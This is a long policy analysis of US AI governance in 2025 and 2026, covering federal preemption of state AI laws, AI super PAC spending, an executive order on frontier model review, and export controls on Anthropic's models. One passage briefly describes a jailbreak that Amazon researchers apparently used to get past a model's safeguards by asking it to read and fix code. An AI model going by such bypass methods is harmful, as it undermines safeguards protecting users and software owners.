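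Hung also sees a constitutional problem. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not issue orders to state legislatures. On this reading, a law that sets no rule for AI companies and only forbids states to enforce their own looks like such an order. The point is arguable. In the same case, the Court said that the 1978 airline law, which also tells states what they may not enforce, is valid because it gives airlines a right to operate free of state rules. Supporters could have argued that their law gave AI companies the same kind of right.

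### The executive order of December 2025

Republican leaders tried again that autumn, as Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported, and again could not get it through Congress. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order, White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that aimed at a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Because a president cannot repeal state laws, he used other means of pressure:

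- The attorney general had to create a task force whose only job was to sue states over their AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would become ineligible for federal broadband money left over after building networks, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider withholding grants from states that passed such laws, unless those states agreed not to enforce them while they received the money.
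- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission had to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides a state law that makes AI models alter truthful answers.

Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law, conceding that he needed one. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticized news outlets for reporting that he had blocked state laws. The broadband condition closely resembled the one the Senate had removed five months earlier. The administration risked a lawsuit by attaching its own conditions to money Congress had already granted, which may be why the order repeatedly defers to existing law.

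The order probably deterred some legislators, but many continued legislating. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act later that month. By the following June, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### xAI's lawsuit against Colorado

The order named one state law, a 2024 Colorado act on "algorithmic discrimination". The act covered AI used in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, medical care and the like. Companies would have had to assess the risk of unfair results, try to prevent them, report to the state and tell consumers about the AI. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, asked a federal court to strike down the act. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins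 xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

The Justice Department (2026) argued that a company can avoid unintended differences between racial groups only by treating people differently by race, which the Constitution restricts. It also objected that the act exempted algorithms meant to increase diversity. The exemption was probably the act's weakest point, since the Supreme Court had ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023. The first argument was broader than the department needed, because it would also apply to federal employment law, which has restricted unintended discrimination since the 1970s.

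No court ruled on any of this. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general that paused enforcement. On May 14 Polis signed a replacement that takes effect in January 2027. It drops the risk assessments and the duty to prevent discrimination, and mainly requires companies to tell people when AI helps make an important decision about them, explain a refusal and offer human review (McDermott, *Colorado AI law in flux*, 2026).

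The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature, but lawmakers had already postponed the original act once, business groups and some consumer advocates disliked it, and the replacement followed the recommendations of a group that Polis had convened the previous autumn. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July against ideological bias in AI still singled out the original act, which Colorado had already repealed.

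The case did not concern catastrophic risk, and Musk had supported SB 1047, a bill that addressed it. The administration's campaign also reached beyond the laws that techno-libertarians had complained about most. In August the department backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). The December order had said a federal law should leave child-safety laws in place, but it placed no such limit on lawsuits.

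### The drafts of 2026

The proposals in Congress became more modest. On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

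The draft's federal duties answered one of the main objections to the moratorium. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) had warned of a "regulatory vacuum" if Congress removed state laws without replacing them. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would probably have preempted SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the state laws most concerned with catastrophe, while sparing most laws on how employers or landlords use AI. Protection against catastrophe would then have depended on the strength of the federal duties.

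By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). As of early December, Congress had passed no general preemption of state AI laws. Like the Clarity Act, these bills expire on January 3 unless they pass first, and the sponsors of any that expire would have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control. EPIC, which has contested every federal attempt since the December order, maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

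### Fifty regimes or one

The best argument for preemption is that one state's AI law can affect people in every state. A lab trains one model and releases it everywhere, and training a different one for each state would be impractical. If California requires a safety test and Texas does not, the lab will run the test, so California's legislators have in effect made a rule for Texans, who cannot vote them out. If two states made contradictory demands, the lab could not obey both.

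Complying with many sets of rules also costs small companies proportionally more. If each state's rules cost a company $20,000 a year in legal work, complying with all fifty would cost $1 million. That is 20% of revenue for a startup with $5 million in revenue, and 0.002% for a company with $50 billion. A patchwork of laws could therefore entrench the largest firms even if none of them lobbied for it.

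These are good arguments, but they don't apply equally to all state laws. The fullest duties in SB 53 and the main duties in the RAISE Act fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which $1 million is at most 0.2% of revenue. A lab can also reuse most of its California safety plan in New York. Companies can easily follow different state rules on the use of AI, since a hiring program can show a notice to applicants in Colorado but not in Utah. Banks and insurers already follow different rules in different states.

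The number of laws was also smaller than campaigners suggested. Adam Thierer, who supported the Blackburn–Cruz compromise, spoke of "over 1,000 AI-related laws popping up". The libertarian magazine Reason counted nearly 100 laws in force and nearly 1,000 bills pending, and most bills never become law. Half the states had passed laws on AI fakes in political campaigns, but those laws mostly concern people who make or spread the fakes.

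Supporters of preemption also argue that the Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Senator Bernie Moreno said in May 2025 that AI "doesn't understand state borders". Courts do sometimes strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the affected farms are in other states. That decision makes it harder for companies to defeat state AI laws on these grounds. Congress can still set a national rule, which is a reason for it to act rather than for states to wait. Scott Wiener said in 2025 that Congress was quite capable of failing to act while banning the states from acting.

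Hung's main reply is that states serve as testing grounds. Colorado is a good example, even though opponents of state laws cite it as a failure. The state tried an ambitious rule, could not make it work and replaced it before it took effect, while the other 49 could watch. Techno-libertarians should like this argument, since Hayek thought central planners lacked local knowledge and the founders of effective accelerationism held that uniform rules slow adaptation.

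The argument for state experiments is weaker for frontier models. Experiments are useful when their effects stay local, but a strict state's rules affect users everywhere, and a catastrophe in a lax state would also harm people elsewhere. Hung proposes that Congress set baselines and let states ask for waivers, or make preemption conditional. Letting states exceed the baseline would protect the public better, but companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Congress has to choose between that protection and the uniform rule companies want.

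### Competition with China

The other argument for preemption is that state rules would slow American companies and let China win. In his order, Trump said that the United States is in a race with adversaries for "supremacy" in AI and that its companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win. OpenAI told the government in March 2025 that China's Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Because this argument is about national strength, techno-libertarians can accept it without believing that technology disperses power. It has also persuaded many politicians who would not call themselves libertarians.

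*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) is the fullest critique. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, accepts that AI matters for national security but argues that dropping rules would improve that security only if three assumptions held.

The first is that a lead lasts. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If rivals catch up that fast, giving up safety rules gains a lead of only a few months. The figures come from users' ratings of chatbot answers, however, so they are weak evidence of abilities such as hacking. A short lead would matter more if a lab could use it to pull further ahead, as Yudkowsky had expected, but then a government should worry more about what its own labs are building.

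The second assumption is that rules slow companies down substantially. Abiri says that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. That overstates their role, since both companies also benefited from large subsidies. Much of the research he relies on concerns pollution, and one review he cites found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. His point is easier to defend for the state AI laws. SB 53 mostly requires labs to publish plans and report incidents, which is little work compared with training a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. His point would be harder to defend for rules that required long delays before release.

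Abiri rejects the third claim, that racing without rules makes a country safer overall. He argues that such a race leaves everyone more exposed, first to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to biological weapons in the hands of small groups, and finally to AI that nobody can control. A model stolen from an American lab would also help the country that stole it. If each government cites the other as its reason for dropping safeguards, both end up less safe, which gives his article its title.

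Supporters of the race can answer that one country's restraint does not bind the other. That is a serious problem for any burdensome limit and a good reason to negotiate with China, but it is a weak argument against a disclosure law. China also regulates its own AI companies. Since 2023 it has required providers of public chatbots to register them with the authorities and pass security reviews, largely to control political content. Washington has slowed Chinese labs by restricting sales of advanced chips, which it can do whether or not states regulate American labs. A notice to job applicants in Colorado seems unlikely to affect the race, except on the Justice Department's broader view that winning it depends partly on quick adoption of AI throughout the economy.

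### Leading the Future and the RAISE Act

While Congress considered preemption, AI investors tried to change who sat in it. Leading the Future, a super PAC network that copied the crypto industry's Fairshake, started in August 2025. Its donors include Andreessen and Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. By February 2026 donors had given it $50 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026). In April the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

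Its first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic New York State Assembly member running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done in California. Hochul insisted on changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53 before she signed it.

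The final RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm, follow them, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents under SB 53. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027. It does not require a license, an outside audit or a shutdown switch, and it poses almost no risk to small companies.

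Supporters of AI safety rules formed their own network, Public First, led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, which it said opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards" (NPR report, carried by WYSU, 2026). Anthropic barred the use of that money in elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million that could go to campaigns, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Molly White told NPR that the contest "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". Both sides had money at stake, though Public First sought rules that would bind its largest known donor.

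The two networks spent $50.7 million on all the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores. As with Fairshake, the advertisements did not always focus on the issue that motivated the donors. Leading the Future's side attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which Lonsdale helped found, citing the company's contracts with immigration authorities. Bores told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that for the donors $100 million was like a venture capital investment whose "returns could be trillions".

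Bores lost the primary in June to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. Leading the Future's spending may have caused his defeat, but nobody can show that it did. Lasher had worked for the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, and had his support, and Bores also benefited from millions spent on his side. In a press report reposted by Encode, Carson called the result a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" and said that pressure from his network had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future, though he had an obvious interest in making these claims. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). If he is right, the attack also publicized a little-known state law.

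### The November midterms

Both networks had strong records in the primaries. An article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won, with one defeat and two races still to come, and that Public First had lost only one of its 11 races, the one in which it backed Bores. Both records are weak evidence of influence, for the same reason as Fairshake's. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that AI groups also spent money on elections in the states, where much of the regulation was coming from.

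The AI super PACs became cautious in the autumn. By October 26 Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. By Sledge's count, just 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. He and the campaign finance researchers he interviewed thought the industry had noticed that voters disliked data centers and feared for their jobs. It may also have expected a bad year for Republicans and kept the money for the next Congress. Sledge also reported that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules.

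*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost in November, including the South Carolina candidate they spent the most on in the general election. Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Only about $80 million of the $250 million that White counted for crypto and AI together came from AI groups, so the two industries' combined defeats in competitive races are better evidence about crypto than about AI.

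The election results are also an unreliable measure of voters' views on AI policy. Democrats won control of Congress, and many of the Republicans who lost might have lost regardless of what AI companies spent. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that anger about data centers helped Democrats in some important races. The newsletter Transformer concluded in November that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Both may be right, since people can oppose a nearby data center without supporting safety tests on frontier models.

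The election changed who must agree to a preemption law. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive for now but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight. Democrats have little reason to override state laws unless they get strong federal rules in exchange, and Trump would have to sign whatever they pass. Companies that wanted a single light national rule in 2025 may have to choose between a stricter one and a different set of rules in each state.

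## The federal review of frontier models in 2026

While the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI, it was starting to control who could use the most capable American models. Trump had begun his term by revoking President Biden's order on AI safety testing. In June 2026 his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, one of which had been public for three days. Two weeks later OpenAI released its new flagship model to only about 20 companies, all of which the government had approved. Congress had passed no law on the review of AI models.

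### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Mythos, had found hundreds of flaws in critical software by itself and written attacks that exploited them, according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. Anthropic did not release the model publicly. Under a program called Project Glasswing, it shared Mythos with the government and a small group of technology and financial companies so they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools.

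Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the administration's change of course to Mythos. Most earlier warnings about catastrophic risk concerned harms that nobody could demonstrate, but Mythos had written attacks on real software. That comes close to the "compelling case" that Adam Thierer said would justify restricting an invention, although the damage was still hypothetical.

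The government began to control access to frontier models before Trump signed any order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, according to tests by OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, but officials did not scrutinize its expansion in the same way.

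Politics may explain some of this difference. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February, when the company tried to negotiate the terms of a contract for classified work, and the department had sought to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". EFF, the digital rights group that John Perry Barlow co-founded, argued in a court brief that the department was violating the First Amendment by punishing an uncooperative company.

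Trump's advisers disagreed about what to do next. In mid-May Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media and said the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the testing, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the response to Mythos.

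### The cancelled signing

By then officials had drafted a milder order that would let developers volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it the following afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* by the law scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026).

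News outlets agreed on who had stopped the order but differed on how. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and David Sacks had spoken with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Sacks had stepped down as the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in March but still had influence. Semafor reported that the three men succeeded because they could appeal to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in Vice President JD Vance's office. An official quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein gave Sacks most of the credit, saying he had called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody" and derailed the order.

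These accounts are compatible, but they all rely on anonymous sources. Meta and xAI did not immediately respond to Axios. Trump said only that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

Kahn cites a Politico report that Sacks feared voluntary review would work as de facto licensing, in which firms need government consent to release a model although no law requires it. Sacks also feared that a later administration could easily make the review compulsory. Earlier that week, he had reportedly indicated that he would not oppose the plan.

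Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the order. Their models were the most likely to face review, and Anthropic was already negotiating with officials over who could use Mythos, so they may have preferred a known procedure to the existing one. Musk and Zuckerberg ran competing labs that the government had not yet restricted. Commercial interest could explain both positions. Musk had backed SB 1047, which was far stricter than this voluntary scheme, so a general objection to AI rules does not explain his reported call.

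Many Trump supporters wanted stronger rules. That week Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 others signed a letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll published the day after the cancellation, 79% of Republican voters favored government safety testing before release, and 87% favored letting the government block models that threaten national security. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, released the poll. Describing the models as a threat probably raised support for blocking them, but the majorities are too large to dismiss as an effect of wording.

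Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order but took the objections seriously. A lab that joined would release its models later than one that did not, and officials who helped choose the early users could favor some companies over others. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute had pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, so testers might struggle to keep up. But Frazier and Rozenshtein thought officials would still intervene without the order, case by case and through private channels. They expected the White House to improvise something harsher if a serious cyberattack followed.

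### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2, twelve days after he had cancelled the ceremony. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) described its text as "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) found two notable differences. The review period fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary gained a consulting role. Sacks publicly accepted the result, saying labs could now take part without delaying their releases.

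Most of the order, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces, concerned the government's own defenses against hackers. Section 3 dealt with frontier models and gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
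2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect important systems.

The 30 days ran before a model's release to trusted partners, not before its public release, and the order set no limit on how long a model could stay with the partners. Because the tests were secret, a developer might not know in advance whether its model was covered. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order did not define a covered model and that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to join. The order covered only hacking, so a model that could help someone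 make a biological virus, or that might escape human control, did not qualify on those grounds.

The drafters had anticipated Sacks's objection. Under Section 3(c), nothing "in this section" authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails*, from a free-market research center, welcomed the order as better than licensing. But Section 3(c) limited only the powers created by Section 3, not the government's powers under other laws. Another clause gave nobody a right to sue under the order, so a developer who felt coerced could not enforce the disclaimer.

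### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards for general use. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

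Officials were apparently worried about a jailbreak, a method of bypassing a model's safeguards. In *Emergency Pod*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, Schneider (2026) mentions a phone call from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable's protections. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it had seen were minor, already known, and ones that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. It also said that banning every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases.

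A security executive quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) called the government's response "way out of line" with Amazon's findings. According to Reuters, Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. This was a reasonable fear about a strong hacking tool, but it hardly explains why ordinary Canadians could not use Fable.

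The law firm Mayer Brown analyzed the legal basis in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and a regulation about sales to foreign military intelligence. He stretched them in at least three ways:

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
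- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software. A bill pending in Congress would have given it the power it now claimed to have.
- It applied a regulation tied to particular countries to every foreigner in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the department's authority. The controls ended before that argument could be fully tested. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 he withdrew the requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had held private talks with officials, and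 Fable returned with new safeguards that switched users to weaker models more often.

*Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos* (2026) includes a reaction comparing the episode with the encryption controls of the 1990s, which it said collapsed "because math does not stop at customs". The legal parallel is close, since the government used export law against software both times. But people could copy an encryption program onto a disk, whereas Fable ran only on computers that Anthropic controlled or rented. The government sent Anthropic one letter, and the model became unavailable worldwide that evening. Because the technology was centralized, the result was much worse than the encryption fight for techno-libertarians who thought governments could not control digital technology.

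The episode also showed that rivalry with China, though important, could be used to argue for either spreading American models or withholding them. In May Trump cancelled the signing because review might erode America's lead over China, and in June Lutnick restricted the models because China might use them. Critics noted that the administration was still willing to sell advanced AI chips to China. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the controls undermined the administration's own program for exporting American AI to allies.

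### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to approved partners at first. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month. No administration had previously asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied the next day. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the company sent officials the names of customers and the officials responded with their views.

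OpenAI said Sol, the strongest version, had not reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety plan. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce a working one. The company said it accepted the limits because this was "the strongest path to broader availability", but that such a process should not become the long-term default (Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026)).

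The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that Thierer had recommended for this kind of work, then tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9. Sam Altman called his talks with Lutnick and Bessent a "collaborative back and forth", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

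After Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI had received a green light, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models. Ten days later, CNBC reported that the government was also deciding which organizations could join Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a similar OpenAI program. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, notes that the White House again described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

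In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order required, but did not publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had seen it. By then Trump and leading AI companies had also signed the White House Accord, a separate set of voluntary commitments.

### Whether this was licensing

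Writers with very different politics described the federal review as de facto licensing. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, Ball called it "de facto involuntary licensing". In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the liberal Center for American Progress, Conner argued that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together did.

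In Anthropic's case the word is almost literal. Lutnick's letter required a license to serve foreigners, and because Anthropic could not separate them from Americans in time, it could not serve anyone without a license. OpenAI's case is less clear, because the company agreed to a request. But it accepted limits it disliked, expecting to reach the market sooner, so it probably thought that refusing would hurt its business, and it had just watched Anthropic lose two models. AT&T's adoption of the Clipper chip was voluntary in much the same way.

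The administration has a fair case too. No statute requires a developer to seek consent, and Trump's order disclaims any such requirement. The restrictions applied to only a few models with strong hacking ability, and the June 12 letter did not restrict Anthropic's other models. Anthropic released a new one, Claude Sonnet 5, at about the time the controls ended.

Critics also sometimes read too much into the events. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, concluded that companies that avoid the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Yet Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards for weeks before its release. Anthropic's experience suggests that cooperation did not protect the company, which is a separate problem. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI openly refused a request, so these cases cannot show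 what would happen to a lab that did.

"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes how the government treated the models with the most advanced hacking ability in June and July, though it would be an exaggeration for AI in general. Whether the term still fits after August depends on a framework that the public has not seen.

This system offered no published criteria, written reasons or right of appeal, all of which usually come with a formal license. Weeks after the restrictions ended, the government had still not officially explained what triggered them or why it lifted them, as Bailey (2026) complained in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*.

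### How libertarians divided

After the June directive, Marc Andreessen posted ironic praise of regulation for bringing order, safety and a growing compliance industry, and joked that AI regulators would once have banned horse-drawn carriages. According to Coinlive, he described the issue as a long-term conflict between freedom to innovate and safety governance. That description omits the fact that the officials who pulled Fable belonged to an administration he had helped elect, which had promised to deregulate AI.

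Others blamed people who warn about AI, and Anthropic in particular. One commentator quoted in *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* said that if a company describes its product as a munition in every press release, a government will eventually take it at its word. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) mentioned the milder view that Anthropic might have avoided the crisis with better political communication. An anonymous source had already told Axios in May that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

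Anthropic's announcement set off the review, but Mythos had in fact found the flaws, and banks and software companies could not have repaired them without knowing about them. The argument implies that labs should keep quiet about dangerous abilities so that the government does not overreact. That silence would weaken the libertarian case for voluntary disclosure, which depends on companies telling the truth when the news is bad for them.

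Cato criticized the government more directly. The day after the directive, Kevin Frazier, one of the two law scholars who had written about the cancelled signing, published *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (Frazier, 2026). He objected to arbitrary power and argued that the law should treat like cases alike, so if advanced hacking ability justified the controls, the government should have applied them to other labs with similar models. Thierer worried in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* that companies out of political favor might have to pull models off the global market "late on a Friday afternoon".

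The views of some libertarians, such as the Cato analyst Juan Londoño, shifted considerably over the summer. In *If the administration panics at every AI advance*, published in the Washington Examiner on May 29, 2026, he credited light regulation for the internet's success and argued that existing voluntary testing was enough. By July 17 he was calling the federal review a "licensing system in disguise" and, in some ways, worse than an FDA for AI. The FDA at least has to base its decisions on specific technical risks and follow a known procedure. He still thought agency approval would lead to regulatory capture and political favoritism, but he now wanted Congress to set clear criteria and limit officials' power by law.

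Ball also called for lawsuits to establish that making, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. He thought lawyers needed better arguments than the old slogan that code is speech. He also thought it was reasonable to worry that winning might endanger milder AI laws, including ones he supports.

The remaining critics blamed the people who had blocked legislation. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that opponents of the order were choosing panicked regulation later over careful regulation now. Bailey wrote for the conservative American Enterprise Institute that federal confusion encouraged states to act. Illinois had just become the first state to require outside audits of AI models, and the people who had fought for light, uniform national regulation had neither light nor uniform rules.

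### Whether a statute would have prevented it

These critics all argue that an absence of law does not produce freedom, because a government that fears for national security will act with or without a law written for AI. If no law fits, officials will use an old one that gives them broad power but contains no standards for AI. In their view, deregulators who blocked AI legislation left the government's power in place and prevented Congress from limiting it.

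The events of June support much of this. Lutnick used export rules written for other purposes, gave Anthropic little explanation, and settled the matter in private talks. But the cancelled signing probably made little difference. If Trump had signed on May 21, agencies would still have had until July 20 to design the process, and the crisis over Fable came on June 12. The lack of a statute explains these events better than the twelve-day delay does. Deregulators were only partly responsible for that lack, since Congress might well have failed to act even without their influence.

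A techno-libertarian can also answer that the improvised process delayed the labs less than a formal review could have. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 18 days, and GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its limited launch. The draft order had allowed 90 days of review, and the signed order allowed 30 before the release to partners alone. But companies can plan around a known delay, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using, without notice and without knowing when it could return.

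The strongest objection is that this administration would have abused any statute. In June it used a 2018 statute, interpreted it in a way that contradicted the Commerce Department's own published opinions, and ignored the spirit of a ten-day-old presidential disclaimer. Officials could stretch a licensing statute in the same way, and it would give them a power designed for controlling AI companies. Conner described how they might misuse secret review, for example by giving only one political party early access to a model or by approving a company in which the president's family had invested. A public law would make such favoritism easier to see but would not rule it out.

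Statutes still differ in how much discretion they give officials. Courts often defer to the executive on national security, and the export rules already gave officials wide discretion. A law could instead require written reasons, set a short time limit, apply the same test to every lab and let a company appeal quickly to a judge. Anthropic asked for something close to this in its June 12 statement, which said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Officials might break such a law too, but a company could then show a court the specific rule they had broken, whereas Anthropic's customer had to argue about what counts as an export.

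These safeguards would do little if officials could bypass them by using export controls. Conner proposed that Congress require disclosure and judicial review for any attempt to restrict an AI model, whatever legal authority the government used. Under such a law, Lutnick could still have sent his letter, but he would have had to explain it publicly and defend it in court, which a licensing system alone would not have required.

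## The labs' calls for a slower pace and the charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay admitting that he was afraid of the systems his industry was building. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it sought regulation for its own benefit. He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Eight months later the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

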